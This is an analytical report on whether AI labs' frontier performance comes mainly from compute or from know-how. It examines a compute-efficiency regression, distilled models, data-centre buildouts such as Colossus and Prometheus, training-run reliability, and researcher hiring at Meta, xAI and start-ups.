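Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about these estimates and repeated the analysis without them. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, and they again find that scale dominates. But they appear to have overcounted the model's training compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion parameters and the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters, as is usual, gives about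 an eighteenth as much. The contribution of compute then falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, while the rise in scores from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.8. The parts of the published breakdown also sum to 1.2, although the total is given as 2.5. This check therefore offers little support for the 80–90% figure. The same overcount may help to explain why DeepSeek, a company known for efficiency, has the smallest advantage of the ten.

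The value of extra compute also seems to depend on model size. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. The period term in that regression implies that shared progress was worth about 51 times the compute, rather than 7.5 times. Random errors in the compute estimates could explain part of this pattern, since they make the effect of compute look smaller. Still, these models are the closest to the frontier, and scale plays a smaller role among them than in the headline result.

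### Who counts as a small developer?

Most of the 809 models are adaptations of other models. The study traces 770 entries on Hugging Face's public leaderboard to 211 base models, and assigns each adaptation the amount of text used to train its base. When a small firm fine-tunes Meta's Llama, its model inherits most of Meta's know-how. If the study attributes that model to the small firm, part of Meta's skill raises the baseline Meta is compared with, which would make the large companies' advantages look smaller than they are.

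The estimated advantages of the labs that matter most here are also very uncertain. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI convert to about 10, 9 and 13 times the compute efficiency of small developers, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it. OpenAI's models in the data are all large and the small developers' are mostly small, so the estimate depends heavily on how much compute is estimated to improve performance. The regression shows that companies differ, but it can't measure how much know-how OpenAI has.

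### When a teacher model looks like skill

Microsoft and Nvidia have by far the largest advantages, at about 60 times each. Both companies have also used stronger models to make smaller ones, and the developer term counts that help as skill.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that earlier models in the Phi family, Microsoft's best-known open models of the period, largely distilled the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. The fourth generation, phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as Llama 2 70B, yet it scores 70.4% on MMLU-Pro (around two-thirds after adjusting for guessing), against 30.2% for the Llama model. GPT-4's outputs helped make this possible, but phi-4's total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 25 times as much on Epoch AI's estimate.

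Microsoft's researchers clearly contributed something of their own. They designed 50 types of synthetic data and carefully filtered web text, and phi-4 beats GPT-4o, the newer version of its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% to 74.6%). Microsoft AI (2026) has since reported a much larger model, MAI-Thinking-1, and says it was trained without distillation from any outside company's model. But a different part of Microsoft built that model, so it is weak evidence of how well the Phi team would have done without a teacher.

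Nvidia's case is easier to quantify. The 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% ends with its Minitron 4B, which the study lists at 10^21.4 FLOP. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) explains that Nvidia took a model with 15.6 billion parameters, measured which parts contributed least, removed them, and retrained the rest to match the original's predictions. The study's figure covers only this retraining, which used 94 billion tokens. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly six times as much as Google's Flan UL2, the model at the start of the 50-fold fall.

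So a company starting from nothing could not have made Minitron 4B with a fiftieth of the older model's compute, because it would first have needed the large model. Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving at 1.8-fold when they count the training of all three models in the family.

### Other tests and newer methods

MMLU-Pro scores may also make some developers look better than they are. Microsoft's phi-4 comes within three points of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, but on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it gets 3.0% and GPT-4o gets 39.4%. If the study had used SimpleQA, Microsoft's advantage would presumably have been far smaller.

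Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems. Scale still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance, but shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5 times, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers can evidently gain a lot by targeting a particular skill.

Reasoning models are a bigger omission. The study leaves out the ten it had data for, including OpenAI's o1, because its figures don't cover the compute these models use while answering. When they are included, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million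 of pretraining needs only $20 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. This helps explain how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. This single advance in method was thus worth more than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured over the preceding two years, but it gave OpenAI only a short lead.

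Estimates of ordinary progress agree more closely. The study's 7.5-fold gain is about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests and leaves out distilled models, so hidden teacher models don't distort its estimates. It puts the yearly gain at five-fold (95% interval 2 to 10) or four-fold (1 to 10), depending on which family of Llama models it uses to gauge the effect of compute.

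### Compute and know-how feed each other

A regression can separate compute from know-how only as far as they vary independently, and each helps a lab get the other. Labs with good models attract customers and investors, then use the money to buy more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly. If Anthropic then trains a larger and better model, the regression will attribute the improvement to scale, even though Anthropic could afford the extra compute because its earlier models were good.

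Labs also gain know-how by using compute for experiments. The study counts the compute used to train each model but not the compute used for experiments, so what a lab learns from them shows up in the regression as a developer advantage. A rival with equally able researchers but too few chips for experiments would probably not learn the same things.

Better methods may also favour labs with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested important innovations by removing them from models and comparing how different designs improve with size. It suggests that some gains appear only at large scale, and that large developers have therefore benefited more than small ones. Mertens and colleagues looked for a rise over time in the value of extra compute. Their estimates point to a rise but are too imprecise to confirm it.

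### Can know-how make up for a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By the regression's estimates, a lab could offset a tenfold compute disadvantage by being ten times as efficient, and Microsoft and Nvidia appear to exceed small developers' efficiency by more than that factor. But these efficiency advantages come largely from small models trained with strong teacher models, so they don't show that a lab could offset such a gap at the frontier.

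Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on the question points out that a better method narrows the gap between two labs only if it helps the one with less compute more. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. The essay applies this test to the ways a lab with less compute might catch up.

A shortage of chips might make a lab more inventive, because it has a strong reason to look for savings and a failed gamble costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. But richer labs can test more ideas at larger scale, and they pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. Many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. The essay concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover, but still predicts that the richer labs will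 innovate at least as fast.

Leading labs benefit from imitation too, since they read open developers' papers and hire their researchers. The essay cites an estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute efficiency, as the essay acknowledges, but an effect of this size gives little reason to think that imitation can replace nine-tenths of a lab's chips.

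Distillation does favour the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from, but the saving is probably less than tenfold, according to the essay. The essay concludes, from evidence it describes as "pretty limited", that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier. It doesn't rule out that they could, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

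The argument is weakest where it treats the three routes separately, because a lab could combine them. If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of four, better methods would have to provide only another factor of 2.5 to cover a tenfold gap. The essay gives reasons to doubt that followers can gain that much on their rivals, but no measurement rules it out.

The time followers take to catch up gives a rough check on how much compute matters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the closed frontier since January. If shared progress is 3.5-fold a year, a lab that has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds none would need almost two years to match the leader's current model. The observed lag is much shorter. Followers have been adding compute, and the gap in final training runs may be smaller than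 the gap in total spending, but distillation and imitation have probably helped too.

A follower can keep its lag constant only if its compute grows along with the leader's. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. It is much less certain about later years, since Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in.

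## Can the computing infrastructure be duplicated?

A follower that wants to match a leader's compute can build or rent a data centre, which provides chips, the network that connects them, power and cooling. It also needs software and engineers to keep a training run going for weeks or months. Companies with enough money and electricity have copied the physical infrastructure quickly.

### How xAI built Colossus

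In spring 2024 xAI, the AI company Elon Musk had founded a year earlier, began turning a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of construction to 24 April. By 2 September the site had 139 megawatts (MW) of server power and the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, says in its *S-1/A* prospectus that this first cluster took 122 days to build, which fits Epoch AI's dates. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a 100 MW data centre on an empty site, but xAI saved some of that time by starting with a factory shell.

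The site reached its current size, about 230,000 chips and 340 MW, in July 2025. Two months later the company removed some chillers while adding new cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that usable capacity fell by about a quarter for seven weeks, presumably because the site could not cool all its chips.

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2, a larger site nearby, online in 91 days. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that workers were clearing land in February 2025 and that the first cluster was running in October, nearly eight months later, so SpaceX must have started counting well after work on the site began. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 of Nvidia's newer processors. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of ordinary data centres, rented halls and weatherproof tents. The latest estimates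 for the three sites are as follows.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on site | April 2024 | February 2025 | April 2022 |
| Computing power, in H100 chips | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 536,000 |
| Server power | 340 MW | 946 MW | 471 MW |
| Capital cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Planned server power | 340 MW (complete) | 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 1,022 MW in 2028 |

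The cost figures come to about $38 million per megawatt at all three sites. They seem to reflect a standard rate, so they aren't evidence for or against SpaceX's claim that it builds more cheaply than its competitors. The power figures are also approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2. But only about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be reversed.

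Construction time matters because the largest sites keep getting more powerful. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a company that took two years to copy today's largest site would open it with about a tenth of the computing power of the largest site at that time.

### What limits a second copy

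Power is the most visible limit. At Prometheus, Meta has put up tents faster than its supplier can finish the gas plants that will run them. Drone video from 31 August 2026 suggested that one plant was running at 139 MW of its 200 MW capacity, and that four of the six tents beside it were in use. Twelve more tents in the north of the site looked finished, but none had its main power supply. Epoch AI expects six of these to start by the end of November and the other six in 2028, when a third gas plant is due, so the second six could stand idle for almost two years.

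Meta is building its own power supply. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the gas company Williams is building two identical 200 MW plants for Meta's site under a ten-year agreement. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest campuses proposed in 2025 would each use several gigawatts and generate their own power off the grid. SpaceX installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

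A newcomer doesn't have to wait for new chips, so chip supply is a less absolute limit than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Still, the biggest buyers worry about supply. In March 2026 SpaceX and Tesla announced Terafab, a chip-making project that SpaceX hopes will protect it from shortages. Terafab's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, roughly a thousand times the server power of Colossus 2, but the partners have not yet settled on any specific projects. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three manufacturers, so a chip designer can't raise output unless those manufacturers do too.

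Export controls make the chip limit much tighter for Chinese companies. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's in November 2026. That is equivalent to about 78,000 H100 chips, fewer than xAI had in Memphis two years earlier. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is larger, and had reached the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

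The remaining limit is capital. SpaceX's AI business invested $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had revenue of $0.8 billion. Few start-ups can raise money on that scale, even with famous founders. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and had raised more than $1 billion by November 2025. At Epoch AI's standard rate, $1 billion would pay for about 26 MW of capacity.

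A company that does have the money can skip construction. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which its rival xAI had built at record speed. It expected to have more than 300 MW within the month. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a lower fee at the start. The drawback for the tenant is that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

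### Keeping a large run going

A company that rents a data centre still has to train a model in it. In a typical large training run, each chip does its share of the calculation, and the chips then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. If one chip or cable breaks, the whole run stops. Sometimes a part stops responding without triggering an error message, and thousands of other chips wait for it. A run can also fail while all the hardware is working if the model's error suddenly jumps, a problem the K2 and OPT teams had to deal with.

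Meta's OPT training run restarted at least 105 times in two months on 1,024 chips, or roughly once every 14 hours. If chips fail independently and at the same rate as in that run, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every eight minutes. OPT predates the current generation of chips, and newer hardware may be more reliable, but a bigger cluster still fails more often than a small one built from the same parts.

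Engineers limit the damage by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. If saving takes C minutes and failures come M minutes apart on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2CM) minutes. The fraction of the run's time lost to saving and repeated work is then about √(2C/M).

A method of saving progress that works on a thousand chips can be useless on a hundred thousand. With a failure every 14 hours and a two-minute save, about 7% of computing time is lost. The approximation behind that figure becomes rough with a failure every eight minutes, but a fuller calculation puts the loss at more than half, even if restarting takes no time. To get back to 7%, the team would have to cut the saving time to about a second.

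Monitoring reduces the time between a fault and the restart. A simple monitor checks whether the run is still completing steps, which catches a stalled connection that produces no error. Better monitors identify the faulty machine, swap in a spare and restart from the last checkpoint without an engineer's help.

Even without interruptions, a training run falls well short of the chips' theoretical top speed because chips spend time waiting for data, and downtime lowers the average further. The OPT run reached 47% of top speed while running and was up 52–59% of the time, so the cluster probably delivered about a quarter of its theoretical maximum over the whole period.

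In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Z.ai get 15–35% of their chips' top speed in pretraining. They chose a lower range than Epoch AI normally uses because they assume these companies train on H800 chips, which have the same top speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, because the model spends much of that stage writing out attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently.

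Pretraining the largest K2 model, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 1.6 million chip-hours on H800s at 35% utilization and 3.7 million at 15%. At $2 an hour, that is $3.2 million or $7.5 million, and a rich company could pay the higher bill. At a site like Colossus 2, a team getting 15% instead of 35% would lose as much output as if $20 billion of the plant had never been built. It might have the money to replace the lost output, but it would also need hundreds of extra megawatts, which are harder to get.

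### Why a copy of the training cluster is not enough

Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and experiments took much of the rest. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a lab has to retest promising ideas on larger models.

Spending figures overstate the experiments' share of the calculations. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research spend more time idle, between runs or while someone looks for a bug. If final runs reached 35% of top speed and everything else only 15%, then the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would buy about 20% of the operations, still a minority.

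A lab also needs compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Anthropic hasn't said how much of this went to final training runs. If the share was the same as OpenAI's in 2024, those runs cost about $0.4 billion, or 6% of the combined total.

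A company that rented an exact copy of a leader's largest cluster for one three-month run would therefore have only a small part of the leader's compute. If it kept the cluster all year, it could run experiments on it too, but every week of experiments would delay its next model. Compute for experiments is in one respect easier to obtain than a training cluster, because small experiments don't have to run in the same building and a lab can spread them over whatever sites it can rent.

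### Pooling compute across countries

A group of middle-sized countries would also have to work with scattered sites. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that such countries could build frontier models together, although none could do it alone. In the memo, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, they call these countries "bridge powers" and propose a partnership with a few core facilities, shared pretraining and a leadership that can act without waiting for every government to agree.

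The compute would come mainly from Europe at first. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all five open on time and the partnership gets all their capacity, it will have at least 500,000 chips at five sites. SpaceX had about 440,000 at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

Frontier computing clusters already cost more than the memo projected. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and warned that such projections were unreliable. Epoch AI put the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion by mid-2026. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the projection covers only computing hardware and Colossus 2 serves several users. But even half of the Colossus 2 estimate would be about three times the 2026 projection.

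Experiments add to the cost of final training runs. The memo projects a cost of about $1.15 billion for the leading training run in 2026. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the partnership's research compute spending, as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, one such run a year would imply a research compute budget of $5 billion to $12 billion a year. The EU commitments that Abecassis and colleagues count on total just over €20 billion. They accept that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment, and hope that better methods will make up for some of the gap. They also assume that the partners can keep buying advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so the project would at first depend on the United States even though it is meant to reduce that dependence.

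When the memo appeared, a multinational frontier lab had no direct precedent. A year later, the three largest operating AI data centres and the five largest planned ones in Epoch AI's ranking were all for American companies. If governments have started such a partnership since, it doesn't have a data centre of that size.

Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They suggest that the partnership could "call home" many of these people with good salaries, enough compute and a responsible mission. But the 87 include researchers who left those countries years ago and now work at American companies, and some come from countries that might not join. A researcher can also be highly cited without having managed a large training run.

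## What happened when companies hired a rival's researchers?

Most people who have managed large training runs work at the leading labs, so a company that wants their experience has to hire them away. Meta did this in 2025 to improve a lab that had fallen behind, and xAI did it in 2023 to start a new one. Other researchers left the leading labs and raised money to start their own. The new teams had very different amounts of compute, so comparing them is more informative than looking at any one of them alone.

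### Meta's new team

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, lagged behind models from American, Chinese and French rivals, as AFP recounts in Japan Today (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then overhauled the company's AI work. Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and the deal brought in Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI lab for 12 years, left.

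Zuckerberg recruited people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often approaching them himself. *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans* (Jones, 2025) found that OpenAI had supplied the largest share of the first group, followed by Google and its DeepMind unit. The recruits included specialists in image generation, synthetic data and reasoning. One had developed the systems that Waymo's driverless cars use to perceive the road.

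Meta reportedly offered researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). The cost of hardware may help explain such large offers. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus, Meta's data centre in Ohio, has cost $17.8 billion so far. A $200 million package is about 1.1% of that, so a researcher who made the site 1.1% more productive would be worth as much as $200 million of extra hardware. This comparison doesn't show whether the researchers deliver such gains. The $14 billion also bought Meta a stake in a working business, so it can't be treated as the amount Meta paid for people.

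The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had taken nine months to rebuild its "AI stack", the software and methods it uses to make models, from scratch. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta kept Muse Spark small and used it to check the new design and training methods before building anything larger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found that Muse Spark trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a hard test of computer work. However, it used 58 million output tokens to complete the full set of tests, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

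Meta quickly improved Muse Spark, whose score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 43 to 54 between April and August, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. Claude Opus 5 led at that point with 61. Part of Meta's gain came with a higher cost per task, so the gain reflects extra compute at the time of use as well as better training.

### How good is Muse Wonder?

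On 12 October 2026 Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta says the models came out of a 14-month overhaul and that it trained them at Prometheus. "These are true frontier models," Wang told Bloomberg (Griffin 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Griffin cautions that developers can game benchmarks and that outside testing had yet to confirm the claim.

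The Hindustan Times lists these scores from the launch.

| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Superintelligence Index | 59.1 | 55.2 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Legal work (Harvey LAB-AA) | 13.1 | 8.6 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Financial analysis (Vals) | 59.1 | 58.9 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Health questions (HealthBench Pro) | 62.3 | 65.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

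Meta's lead is clearest in the first two rows, but the first index shares its name with Meta's slogan, "personal superintelligence", and every model scores low on the legal test. The last row is the best evidence, because it comes from an outside company and covers many kinds of task. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that this result put Meta second, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The cheaper Muse Wonder scored 52, just below GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. On this evidence, Meta's claim to have reached the frontier is fair, at least for the more expensive of the two models.

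Results since October are less informative about Meta's position. By early December, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index with different tests, so Muse Wonder's score of 44 in its *Meta* isn't comparable with the earlier 52. The list leaves out Muse Wonder Full, so it doesn't show whether Meta's best model is still close to the lead.

Meta's consumer app, also called Muse, reached the UK in November after millions of downloads in the United States. Shortly before the UK launch, Reuters reported that some Meta staff were worried about how well the app worked. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) cites a message containing random bank balances as an example, and says most of the problems came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. The app runs on Muse Spark, so these complaints are about the older model.

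Meta itself attributes much of the new models' performance to their size. Its researchers tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort, on tasks they had targeted in post-training and tasks they hadn't. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks with more reasoning effort. But Muse Wonder Full scored higher on those tasks than a Muse Spark model would have with the same score on the targeted ones. Meta's explanation is that skills from post-training carry over more effectively when the underlying model is larger and stronger.

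Two models are too few to separate the effect of size from everything else Meta changed between them, but the timing is consistent with size mattering. Meta was seven points behind the leader in August, with its small models, and two points behind in October, with large ones. Artificial Analysis revised its index in between, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but on the December version Muse Wonder also scores seven points above Muse Spark 1.3. The people Meta hired had already been there for months when it closed most of the gap. They may have needed that time to build the larger models, or they may have needed the data centre.

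### xAI had the people and the chips

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, who came from leading labs. The company had enough money and hardware to open the first part of its Colossus data centre the following year. But by mid-March 2026, nine of the eleven had left. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports six departures since January.

Musk made the admission in that title in a post, adding that he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". He had brought in staff from his other companies, SpaceX and Tesla, to assess xAI's employees and dismiss those they judged weak. He also went back through rejected job applications to look for people xAI should have interviewed. The Indian Express puts xAI's workforce at just over 5,000 at the time, against more than 4,700 at Anthropic and more than 7,500 at OpenAI. xAI therefore trailed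 Anthropic despite having slightly more employees. These totals include many people who don't develop models, so they're a rough guide to the number of research staff.

Musk worried most about xAI's weakness in coding. Bloomberg reported that xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude to write software. Musk wanted to close the gap by the middle of 2026 and again tried to do so by hiring, this time two senior people from Cursor, a start-up that makes a coding assistant. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion and closed the deal in August.

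At about that time, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were there to help it catch up, according to a report in The Information summarised by Pearl (2026) in *Not 'Used to Losing'*. According to the same report, which relies on five anonymous insiders, 45 Cursor employees had left since April, although new hires had more than replaced them.

By outside measures, xAI has done better than the turmoil suggests. Its Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the August version of the Artificial Analysis index, level with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and seven points behind the leader. A company less than four years old had got about as far as Meta, which had been building large language models since before OPT. But xAI had not caught up with the leader, and Musk appears to have missed his own deadline, judging by his remarks in August.

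A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain xAI's bad results, since its owner could spare all of Colossus 1 for Anthropic, the lab it most wanted to overtake. The loss of nine founders may have been a consequence of those results rather than their cause, since two of them reportedly left after Musk complained that xAI's coding tools were worse than its rivals'. The departures may still have made it harder for xAI to recover.

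### Founders who left to start their own labs

Anthropic is the clearest success among companies founded by researchers from leading labs. A group from OpenAI, including several people who had worked on GPT-3, started it in 2021. Five years later its Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index. The founders left behind OpenAI's code, data and machines, so at least one group of experienced people has rebuilt what a frontier lab needs and then overtaken its former employer.

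Starting a frontier lab was much cheaper in 2021. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and a start-up could raise several times that. Anthropic could therefore train competitive models early, attract customers and investors, and spend more on each new model as the frontier became more expensive. A group that leaves a lab today has to pay the higher cost from its first model.

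Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, has had more mixed results. It quickly became an established developer, and AFP, reporting on Llama 4's troubles, listed France among the countries whose companies were producing better models at the time. But Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to a compilation by the machine-learning researcher Raschka. Muse Wonder's 44 comes from version 5.0.2, so the comparison is approximate, but small revisions to the index are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Mistral shows that a few experienced founders can create a lab that makes its own models, but it is much weaker evidence that they can keep that lab at the frontier.

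Two newer companies had famous founders and a lot of money, but far less money than the leading labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, Silicon Valley's largest seed round at the time. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in late 2024. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025.

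By January 2026 Thinking Machines had released some research papers and one product, Tinker, which helps other developers fine-tune open models. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing. Kahn and Goldman suggest that both companies have struggled to get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to customers who buy in bulk. But a lab without customers can use nearly all its compute for research.

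Neither company clearly shows what talented founders can do with less compute, because a lab that releases no frontier model may not have been trying to build one yet. Sutskever has said that Safe Superintelligence might release no product until it has found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe, so its lack of releases is consistent with what he said. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some Thinking Machines employees had been frustrated by unclear product plans, but that these problems had since been resolved.

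### Why the recruits keep moving

Both start-ups also lost some of the people investors had backed. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. At least two other researchers left in the same week, one also for OpenAI. Lilian Weng resigned in August, the fourth co-founder to leave, and The Information reported that she too was returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

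The companies that hired these researchers could not always keep them either. Tulloch decided to leave Meta after about a year, and Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he delayed leaving until the company had launched Muse. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Meta after about seven months. Within one year, Metz had worked for three companies trying to build frontier models.

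Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the same pattern elsewhere. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Several of Meta's most expensive recruits left soon after they arrived, some of them for OpenAI. These examples don't show what share of researchers stay, because reporters write about well-known people who leave and rarely about the much larger number who don't. A list of departures can therefore make a fairly stable lab look chaotic.

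When Meta was recruiting from OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Half a year later, according to the former OpenAI researcher, people were leaving Thinking Machines mainly because OpenAI had offered them "insane packages". Researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they care about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Others expect AI to take over more of their work, and want to sell their expertise while it is still scarce.

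This creates a vicious circle for a start-up. It can offer less compute and riskier shares than an established lab, so its best-known people are easy to poach. Investors dislike seeing founders leave, which makes it harder to raise money for more compute. The former OpenAI researcher guessed, as an outsider, that OpenAI had timed its January hires to disrupt a funding round that Thinking Machines was negotiating.

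A company can also hire a whole team, which should preserve more of what its members know how to do together. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for security weaknesses. It split the three founders between two executives. Four months later it let the whole group go. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026) for *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, the spokesperson attributed the separation to different approaches to work. Meta had hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build AI agents, the same way earlier in the year.

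When researchers change jobs, leading labs can gain as well as followers. Someone who returns to OpenAI after a year at Thinking Machines brings back whatever they learned there. But the law limits what people can take with them. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

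### Labs that caught up without these recruits

DeepSeek built its team largely without hiring from American labs and pays early-career researchers much less than the richest labs do, yet it released R1 only four months after o1 came out. Kahn and Goldman make the same point about Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Both companies have made competitive models without recruiting the researchers American labs compete for.

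In August 2026, a year after Meta started its hiring campaign, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each scored 54. Moonshot, a Chinese company under export controls, had made no such hires. Meta passed Moonshot only when it released the larger Muse Wonder Full.

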